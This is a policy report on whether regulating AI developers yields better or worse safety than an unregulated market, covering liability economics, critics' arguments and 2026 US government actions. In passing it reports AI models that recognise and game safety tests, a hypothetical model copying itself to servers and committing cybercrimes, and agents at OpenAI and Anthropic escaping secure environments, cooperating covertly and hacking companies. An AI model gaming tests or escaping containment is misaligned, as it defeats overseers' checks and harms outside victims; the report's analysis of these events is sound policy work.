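# Does regulating AI development make safety measures better or worse than an unregulated market would?

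## What it means for regulation to lower safety

Safety regulation requires firms to take precautions before anyone gets hurt. Governments apply it to medicines, aircraft, power stations, factories and restaurant kitchens. A few have begun to apply it to companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can write, program and do many other tasks. Critics usually object that such rules cost too much. Some also argue that safety rules for AI developers would lead to worse safety measures than a free market would produce. Their opponents hold that the market produces too little safety and that rules correct this.

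In this report, a safety measure is anything a developer does to prevent harm from its product, such as testing, safeguards, security, monitoring or delaying a release. A rule backfires when it leaves safety lower than it would have been without the rule. Whether a rule backfires is a narrower question than whether it is worth having. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that regulators should correct market failures at reasonable cost, not eliminate risk. By that standard, a rule can make people safer and still not be worth having.

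### Effort, direction and results

People who argue about whether a rule improved safety often mean different things by "safety". They may mean effort (the money, staff and time firms put into precautions), direction (whether that effort goes to the dangers that matter) or results (how much harm people suffer).

A developer can put more effort into safety without reducing harm. If it doubles its testing staff but the new testers all look for rude language, when the serious danger is help with cyberattacks, the extra testing does nothing to prevent the attacks. Testing can also become less useful even as its budget grows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

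Total harm depends on how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell separates how carefully people drive from how many miles they drive. A law that delays a product for a year prevents a year of its harm (and a year of its benefits) without making the product any safer.

A critic can show that a law produced a lot of paperwork, which is evidence about direction, and a defender can show that companies hired safety staff after a law passed, which is evidence about effort. Both would still need to show whether harm went up or down.

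### The regimes under comparison

"Regulation" covers several arrangements that work quite differently. The table compares three of them with the two alternatives that need no product-specific safety law.

| Regime | What the firm must do | When an outsider checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unregulated market | Nothing specific to the product, but pay for harm if a court orders it | After harm, if a victim sues |
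| Self-regulation | Keep to standards that the firm or its industry wrote, without legal force | Only if the firm or industry arranges it |
| Disclosure rules | Publish or report certain facts, such as test results or accidents | When a report falls due |
| Safety floor | Reach a legal minimum level of safety | At any time, whether or not harm has occurred |
| Pre-release approval | Wait until a public authority agrees to the sale or deployment | Before release |

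Even in an unregulated market, courts enforce liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if its precautions fell short of what the court considers due care. According to Shavell (2012), the main difference between negligence and regulation is that regulators ordinarily check a firm's conduct whether or not it has caused harm, while courts examine it only after harm has occurred.

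Disclosure rules work mostly through the market, by giving customers, insurers and courts information that a firm might have kept to itself. Pre-release approval replaces the firm's judgement with an official's. We have no reason to expect both to have the same effect on safety, and evidence about one applies to the other only where both work by the same mechanism. Most industries also mix regimes, so a company may need approval to sell a product and still face lawsuits over it.

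### Why an unregulated market produces some safety

The most direct pressure on firms to make safer products comes from customers. Suppose one water heater costs $500 and will on average do $100 of damage to its buyer's home, while another costs $540 and will on average do $20 of damage. A buyer who knows this compares $600 with $560 and picks the safer heater. In Shavell's analysis, when buyers can see each firm's risk, competition brings firms to the efficient level of care even without liability. This is the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

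The result depends heavily on what buyers know about risk. If they know only the average risk across the industry, a firm that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it, so no firm spends anything on safety unless courts make firms pay for harm. This matters for AI models because few customers can test them thoroughly.

Reputation fills part of the gap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic work in which reputation raises care when buyers lack good information, though less so as competitors multiply or their products grow more alike. Insurers can help too. Car insurers jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

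Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. The provider may spend too little, because its fees do not fully repay it for the value of its safety work. The model covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophes, so it supports the case for market-driven safety only for everyday failures.

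### Where the market falls short

Customers have much less reason to punish a firm for harming other people than for harming them. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders an externality. Trout gives the example of an AI model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought anything from the developer, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

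Outsiders could in principle pay for their own protection. Shavell describes a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of harm that a $100 filter would prevent. A neighbour would gain by paying the factory any amount between those sums to install the filter. But such bargains fail when the victims are numerous, do not know that they are at risk, or cannot tell in advance who will injure them. All three conditions are likely in a large AI accident. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI firms likewise underinvest in safety when they keep the gains from speed and others bear the risk. It proposes liability backed by compulsory insurance or capital requirements as the remedy.

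An unregulated market can address externalities through liability. This can work well for ordinary accidents, because a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a strong incentive to prevent it. Liability fails when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, which makes the firm what lawyers call judgment-proof. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has.

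In Shavell's analysis, a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for takes too little care and enters dangerous lines of business that it should have stayed out of. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Legislators have sometimes capped liability even lower, as they have for nuclear operators. The firm also has little reason to insure itself. If a party with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would not have borne without insurance.

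Compulsory insurance solves this only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care, which is worse than leaving the firm uninsured with its own assets at stake.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company worth $100 billion builds an AI system with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss (probability times size) is $100 billion. A $5 billion safety measure would halve the risk.

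The measure costs $5 billion and is well worth it for society, because cutting the risk of a $10 trillion loss by half a percentage point saves $50 billion in expectation. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so the same cut in risk saves it only $0.5 billion. If it looks only at its own money, it will not pay for the measure.

Under strict liability, the company would have to be worth more than about $1 trillion before the measure paid for itself, or $2 trillion if victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes due care is not liable. If a court would accept the $5 billion measure as due care, buying it would spare the company the whole 1% risk of losing $100 billion. That is an expected saving of $1 billion, which is still less than the measure costs.

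The example leaves out motives other than money. Executives and shareholders would presumably prefer not to live through a $10 trillion disaster, and some would pay to avoid one even at a loss. How much these motives affect what companies do is an empirical question.

The larger the loss, the more the judgment-proof problem matters for real AI companies. Trout tested a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it, while many AI startups plausibly could not. Trout concluded that other distortions mattered more, such as the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs a lot upfront and also benefits rivals. That seems right for a $20 billion accident. But the loss in the example is $10 trillion, which is 500 times larger and would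 exceed the assets of any of these companies.

### When a rule could make things worse

A law that required the $5 billion measure would close the gap at once if the regulator knew that the measure existed and worked. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

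These considerations conflict for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developers usually know their own systems better than an agency does, which favours liability. But they could cause losses beyond their assets and harms that victims cannot trace to a source, which favours rules. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that courts may be the cheaper way to control very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules takes time and money even if nothing goes wrong. That argument has some force for rare, moderate accidents. For a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, the administrative savings would be tiny compared with the losses.

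Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics, and the model is useful because it shows exactly when a safety floor can and cannot backfire. Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm an accident would do, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. Society does best when each firm minimises

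*x + p(x) · h*

Under liability alone, the firm instead minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the firm spends too little. A regulator could order it to spend more. But the regulator in the model knows only how *h* varies across the industry and not which firm has which value, so it sets one standard to suit a firm of average danger. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

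If the minimum standard replaces liability, some dangerous firms that had been spending more than the standard because they feared lawsuits can cut their spending to that level, which makes them less safe. If the standard is added to liability, this cannot happen, because each firm spends either what the standard requires or what it would have spent anyway, whichever is greater. Shavell finds that using both is generally best, with a standard somewhat lower than a regulator would set without liability.

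A safety floor that leaves liability in place can therefore backfire only through something the model omits. The model treats care as a single quantity, so firms cannot direct it at the wrong danger. It also leaves out competition between firms and rules that drive work to a less careful developer. The critics' arguments about AI rules rely on mechanisms of this kind, and the model cannot show whether they are strong enough to outweigh the direct effect of a floor.

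### What to ask of each case

Any claim that a rule raised or lowered safety needs a comparison, and very few industries have an unregulated market to compare with. Researchers more often compare strict rules with mild ones, or firms that inspectors visited with firms they did not. If safety was worse under a strict rule than under a mild one, that supports the mild rule but is not evidence that having no rule would have been better still.

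How the researchers made the comparison also matters. A theoretical model shows what follows from its assumptions. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, unless the researchers find a way to separate them from the effect of the rule. Selecting firms for inspection at random deals with that problem, but governments seldom do it. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe usually come from expert judgement or from a model built on it.

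It also matters whether the researchers measured safety measures or harm. They can measure harm from frequent accidents by counting injuries, but this mostly doesn't work for catastrophes. If the 1% in the invented example were an annual risk, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90%, or about 95% with the $5 billion measure in place. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the company had bought the measure, so evidence about catastrophes has to come from the precautions themselves or from estimates of the risk.

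## The argument that AI regulation makes AI less safe, and the replies

The case that regulation would make AI less safe comes mostly from blog posts, essays and forum threads. Some people who argue this expect AI to go well, while others think it could kill everyone. They have measured very little, but they describe several mechanisms that Shavell's model leaves out.

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) presents four mechanisms as short fictional scenes. 1a3orn deliberately made some of them mutually exclusive and does not expect all four to happen, but would expect more than one if heavy regulation passed. The table adds the main mechanisms other critics describe and lists the records that could show whether each one operates.

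| How a rule could lower safety | What would show it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety staff drop useful work to satisfy an outdated rule | Time and money spent on other safety work before and after the rule |
| Officials approve established firms and refuse small safety projects | Approval rates and waiting times by type of applicant |
| Compliance costs drive out small developers | Which firms leave the market, and how careful the remaining ones are |
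| Firms pass off new models as updates of old ones | Independent tests of models that developers declared to be updates |
| Development moves to less careful developers abroad | Where researchers and computing power go, and what precautions apply there |
| Politicians turn concern about catastrophe to other ends | The share of a law's duties that address severe harm |
| Firms promise less once the law holds them to their promises | Successive versions of the same firm's safety commitments |
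| A weak law uses up the demand for a stronger one | Later laws in places that did and did not pass a weak one |

These are all empirical claims, but testing most of them would require several years of evidence from a law in operation. No such evidence exists for some broader claims, such as the claim that a government would be worse than a company at controlling a very capable AI system.

### Safety staff working on the wrong problem

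1a3orn's first scene is set at an AI company whose new model needs approval from a fictional federal agency. The agency objects that the model is slightly worse than the previous one at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. Alice, on the company's safety team, has spent two months looking for dangerous capabilities that the standard checks might have missed. Everyone in the scene knows the rules are out of date, but Alice's manager orders her to fix the face recognition instead or lose her job.

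This lowers safety only if the company takes the hours from other safety work instead of hiring more people, and if the work it drops is worth more than the work the agency wants. The second condition is unclear in the scene, since Alice and a colleague have found nothing dangerous in three months of combined effort. 1a3orn expects real cases to be far more common than the scene suggests, citing the review boards that approve research on human subjects and the number of rival theories about what AI safety requires.

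The little evidence available suggests that whether a safety duty wastes effort depends on the duty. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which AI practitioners devised 14 strategies for meeting legal requirements and rated each for effort and impact. They rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as high effort and low impact. They rated transparency and human oversight as low effort and high impact, or close to it, and performance evaluation as high on both. These are opinions from one workshop, and they don't show that anyone dropped better work to comply, but they make it hard to argue that safety duties in general waste effort.

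The same practitioners took documentation seriously when they saw it as a way to understand and improve their own system, and treated it as a formality when they saw it as proof for outsiders. So how a regulator presents a duty may affect how much safety it produces.

### Rules that suit established firms

In another of 1a3orn's scenes, a small group wants to run a harmless interpretability experiment, meaning a study of how a model works inside. The agency refuses the group the computing power but approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and defence contractors. These organisations have long-standing relationships with the government, and the agency designed its forms around their requests. 1a3orn compares this to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental reviews in the United States. In practice, NEPA has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects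 but don't cover many similar renewable ones.

This can happen only if developers need permission. A duty to publish test results gives officials nothing to refuse.

1a3orn also imagines a law that requires a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. In this scenario, the law eliminates the useful open-source models, which people could download, study and modify. Everyone then has to buy from a few giant companies, whose profits double, and three corporations end up making more than half of all goods manufactured in America.

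The economist John Cochrane thinks that companies want this kind of protection. In an essay quoted at length in the commentary *Cochrane's Law*, he argues that industries such as airlines and railroads used regulation to keep out competitors. He says large technology companies now use fear about AI safety in the same way against startups and open-source developers. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules or their enforcement are shaped to suit the regulated firms. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now* (2026), Cochrane added that a company that has put $100 billion into a model that will be out of date within months badly needs to keep rivals from building on its ideas.

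That is a good reason to expect capture, but capture doesn't always make products more dangerous. One commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* (2023), a post that makes a similar case, thought that even a captured regulator would help by limiting how many companies build advanced AI. Another replied that leaving the technology to a few companies guarantees a dystopia of a familiar kind. Both may be right, because they have different dangers in mind. With fewer rivals, a company may have more time for testing and more reputation to lose, but it also gains power that nobody can easily check.

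### Disguised models and work moving abroad

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argues that governments are mostly incompetent and beholden to special interests. It predicts that companies will avoid costly recertification by pretending that a more capable and more dangerous model is a slightly improved old one, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent. The post gives little reason why AI should differ from public health, the environment and financial stability, where it accepts that enforceable rules are needed and that having none would probably be worse.

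One commenter objected that its argument does not support its title, because a weak regulator may achieve nothing, but that would leave safety where it was. This seems right to me for simple evasion, so the critic of regulation must also show that the disguise changes what the company builds or tells people. For example, a developer might avoid a safer redesign because it would count as a new model. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) found that the European Union's AI Act gave firms an incentive to sidestep it, but that there was little documentation of them doing so by mid-2025.

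It is easier to see how regulation could lower safety by driving AI developers abroad. 1a3orn imagines a hit film about an AI catastrophe frightening the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers move to India and Australia. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was before the shutdown, but it is being developed in countries that care less about safety, and the safety research Americans did on weaker models in the meantime is useless. 1a3orn does not think this exact outcome is likely. The scenario also depends on something close to a total ban, and a requirement to run tests would give companies much less reason to leave.

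Critics of AI rules often imagine China as a lawless competitor. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. One assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Abiri also doubts that moving faster brings much advantage. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power.

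Abiri concludes that a country that gives up safety rules for speed takes on lasting risks in return for a lead of a few months. But a lead that short could also worry the other side, because a slow approval process could use it up. And a Chinese rule that delays a chatbot while officials review its content does not show that Chinese developers take equal care to prevent catastrophes.

### Whether companies look further ahead than governments

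The argument in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) is about incentives, so it would apply even to competent officials. Nearly all the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so Tabarrok expects politicians to ignore it, as he thinks they have ignored public debt and climate change. He expects them to respond instead to organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

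On the forum LessWrong, the commenter cousin_it asked why anyone would then leave the problem to firms, which care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make firms look further ahead than governments. For example, a retiring farmer will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. Cousin_it replied that this argument would also make democracy pointless, because it assumes that politicians serve only themselves.

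The farm example works because a buyer would suffer from the exhausted soil and so pays less for the farm. A share price also reflects future losses, but only those that fall on shareholders, which cannot exceed what the company is worth. Asset prices can therefore make a firm plan for the long term without giving it enough reason to avoid harming outsiders. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

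AI firms may also lack the patience to guard against rare liabilities. Trout argues that for many fast-growing AI firms, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat to survival than a rare liability, since a startup that misses its growth targets can lose its investors. Researchers could test this by comparing how much an AI company's valuation falls, if at all, when evidence of a severe risk in its models comes out and when news comes out that a rival has overtaken it.

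Tabarrok also worries that governments will race to build AI weapons however they regulate private companies, much as they restricted civilian nuclear power while building nuclear arsenals. David Mathers replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a government can spend what it likes on military AI however strictly it regulates companies. He added that companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, so rules that slow them would also slow military uses. If Mathers is right, safety rules don't cause the danger from military spending, though they fail to remove it.

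Tabarrok's last argument is that advocacy can end up serving causes other than the advocates' own. Environmentalists in the 1970s got the powerful laws they wanted, but he says that one of them, NEPA, now obstructs solar and wind farms. Public fear of AI can be redirected too. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023, a senator quoted his warning that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs.

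A commenter named tlevin accepted that some regulations backfire but asked for a reason to expect AI rules to resemble NEPA. Tabarrok, tlevin argued, would have to show that such failures are more relevant or more numerous than successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals. That is a fair demand, but nobody in the exchange offered a count of failures or successes.

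Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that governments will regulate AI anyway, so careful advocates can only choose whether the rules include their best ideas. Similarly, a commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that if bills such as New York's RAISE Act fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. These are good reasons to work on better laws, but they don't establish whether such laws would lead to better safety measures than an unregulated market would.

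### The comparison with having no rules

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with the direction of AI policy, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong. They support it because they think disaster is even more likely without rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He compared regulating to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

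At minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to have reporting duties. They would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run an AGI project in secret. They would also have to publish what goals and limits their AI systems should have and why they believe training has produced them, so that outsiders could see how weak the arguments were. He was wary of rules built around tests and safeguards, which were more popular with policymakers, because he thought they ran a high risk of regulatory capture.

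The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that supporters had not thought much about how capture could do harm. He thought the rules the most worried people want have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He thought this risk might be enough to divide people who put the chance of disaster at 10% from those who put it above 80%.

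The disagreement is easier to see with some notation. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a rule, *r* the share of that risk that the rule removes, and *a* the risk that it adds through capture or incompetence. The rule reduces the total risk only if

*p · r > a*

Suppose a rule removes a tenth of the existing risk and adds 3 percentage points of new risk. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% should support the rule, because they expect it to remove 8 points and add 3. Someone who puts it at 10% should oppose the rule, because they expect it to remove 1 point and add 3. Two people can therefore agree about what the rule does but disagree about whether to pass it, because they estimate the existing risk differently.

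Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would raise the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that he put the risk at not much more than 10%, so hardly anything could have so large an effect. All of these numbers are personal guesses. The notation still shows why a reporting rule is easier to defend than a licensing rule. A reporting rule gives officials few powers to misuse, so *a* is small, and the rule can pass the test even if it removes only a little risk.

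Both camps also cite aviation. A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* granted that the 737 MAX showed signs of regulatory capture, but noted that air travel is heavily regulated and extremely safe. Cochrane, by contrast, asks in *Cochrane’s Law* whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a modern Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He argues that regulators got aircraft right because they waited for experience.

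Cochrane therefore concludes his essay *AI, Society, and Democracy* by recommending competition, the rule of law and institutions that fix problems as they occur. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reaches a similar position on legal grounds, arguing that the law should not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane also objected that supporters of pre-release approval had identified no market failure, and that officials with the power to approve chatbots would soon use it to censor them.

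The censorship worry has some merit wherever officials decide what a model may answer. The complaint about market failure is weaker, because externalities and judgment-proof firms are standard market failures, and both apply to large AI accidents. The advice to wait suits harms that are frequent and limited, as early air crashes were, but it doesn't work if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. The aviation comparison also has a problem because engineers agree fairly well on what makes an aircraft safe, while according to 1a3orn there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists.

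### What required testing costs

Several of the ways critics say regulation reduces safety become stronger as compliance gets more expensive. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American proposals, which would require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

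Two nonprofits already run such tests, METR on about $5 million a year and Apollo Research on about $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. That is at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for rules advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits. He estimated that the United States could then still train a model about 9.8 times bigger than China's best, instead of 10 times bigger.

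Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, replied that a company cannot separate testing from the rest of its work so neatly. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he thought the department slowed the business by far more than its 2.5% share of staff. He also expected rules to accumulate over time and discourage talented young researchers. Krishnan still favoured some requirements, including tests before release and protection for whistleblowers.

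Alexander meant his tenfold increase to cover delay and complexity, so the two disagree about whether tenfold is enough. Neither has measured it. Comparing how long companies take to release a model after training it, before and after a testing law takes effect, would give better evidence than either estimate.

Research on the EU AI Act has produced much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These don't contradict Alexander, because €400,000 is less than 0.002% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but it could be a heavy burden for a startup with a small product. A law that applies to small developers could therefore drive some of them out, as 1a3orn fears, while barely affecting the largest companies.

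Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules can speed companies up. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%. Financial firms that completed a British regulator's supervised testing scheme later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. I put little weight on either number, because IBM was describing its own programme and the firms that complete such a scheme are probably already stronger than average. Abiri admits that bad rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they regulate at all.

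Most of this dispute is about speed, but slowing a company down does not necessarily make it less safe. The money a developer spends on required tests is spending on safety, and it lowers safety overall only if it replaces better precautions or lets a less careful rival get ahead. Alexander argues that regulation could even help developers stay ahead of rivals, because security rules that stop an AI system from escaping a data centre also make it harder for foreign spies to steal the model.

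### Weak rules

Rules that are cheap to follow are the least likely to drive developers abroad or out of business, but they may not achieve much. Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, he gives required testing only a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, because an AI system clever enough to kill everyone could also fool its tests.

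Dickens describes two ways in which even a light rule could backfire. A law might require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies might respond by publishing frameworks that commit them to nothing. This would be a loss only if they would have kept stricter promises voluntarily, and Dickens expects them to drop their frameworks whenever these become inconvenient. Politicians might also decide that they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in stronger rules.

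However, he expects published test results and whistleblower protections to expose alarming behaviour that companies might otherwise hide. Such a warning could persuade governments to act while they still have time. Governments would also learn from monitoring which companies can build advanced AI, and they would need to know this to enforce stricter rules.

The question of whether weak laws lead to strong ones resembles one that psychologists have long studied, which is whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. This is called the foot-in-the-door effect. The most rigorous evidence that Dickens found was a 1983 review of experiments on the effect, which had mixed results, some of them the opposite of what the effect predicts. The experiments tested individuals, not legislatures, so they are weak evidence about AI laws either way. Dickens still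 supports weak rules, but would rather spend his own effort on strong ones.

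## Frontier AI companies under voluntary commitments

Frontier developers in the United States have mostly worked under their own voluntary commitments, which are weaker than any of the laws Dickens considers. Congress has passed no safety law for their models, and California, New York and the European Union have only recently imposed duties. The companies' record since 2023 is therefore the most direct evidence of how AI companies in a market handle safety when the law doesn't require it, though how direct depends on what other pressures they were under.

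### Courts and consumer law

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI now faces a class action over the attack. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer-fraud law and cite the state's new frontier AI law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, so even this suit relies partly on AI-specific law.

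Anthropic warned investors about similar claims in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It wrote that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply when a chatbot does harm. This uncertainty weakens the incentive that liability provides, because a company that can't tell which precautions a court would accept as due care has reason to be cautious in general but doesn't know which measures would protect it.

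State governments can also sue under consumer law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. As Tech Policy Press reported that month, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for young users. These suits give the company a strong reason to prevent everyday harm to its own users, but much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that harms outsiders, for the reasons Shavell gives.

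Consumer law can also give a voluntary promise some legal force, since a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't run may be deceiving its customers. The company can avoid that legal risk by either running the safeguard or no longer advertising it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking into other systems. Each also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review its progress.

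*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed for this in December. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

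President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The same article describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten further pledges that several of the same companies made in Britain in December. It is also unclear whether those pledges are binding.

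The Accord is self-regulation, because each company hires its own auditor and the assessments are described only in broad terms. But breaking a promise to a president may be riskier for a company than breaking one to the public, because the federal government has other ways to hurt it.

### Whether officials already vet models before release

Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, American AI companies already face the strictest kind of safety regulation in practice, even though no statute requires them to get approval before release.

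In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the agreements then covered every major American frontier developer, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Letting officials test a model does not give them power to stop its release.

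Trump then signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

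Ten days later the Commerce Department, acting under a different law, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign and American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, it ended the order on 30 June.

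OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch.

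The legal basis for the Anthropic order is thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

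The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that the order relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

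Critics on the left and right call the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

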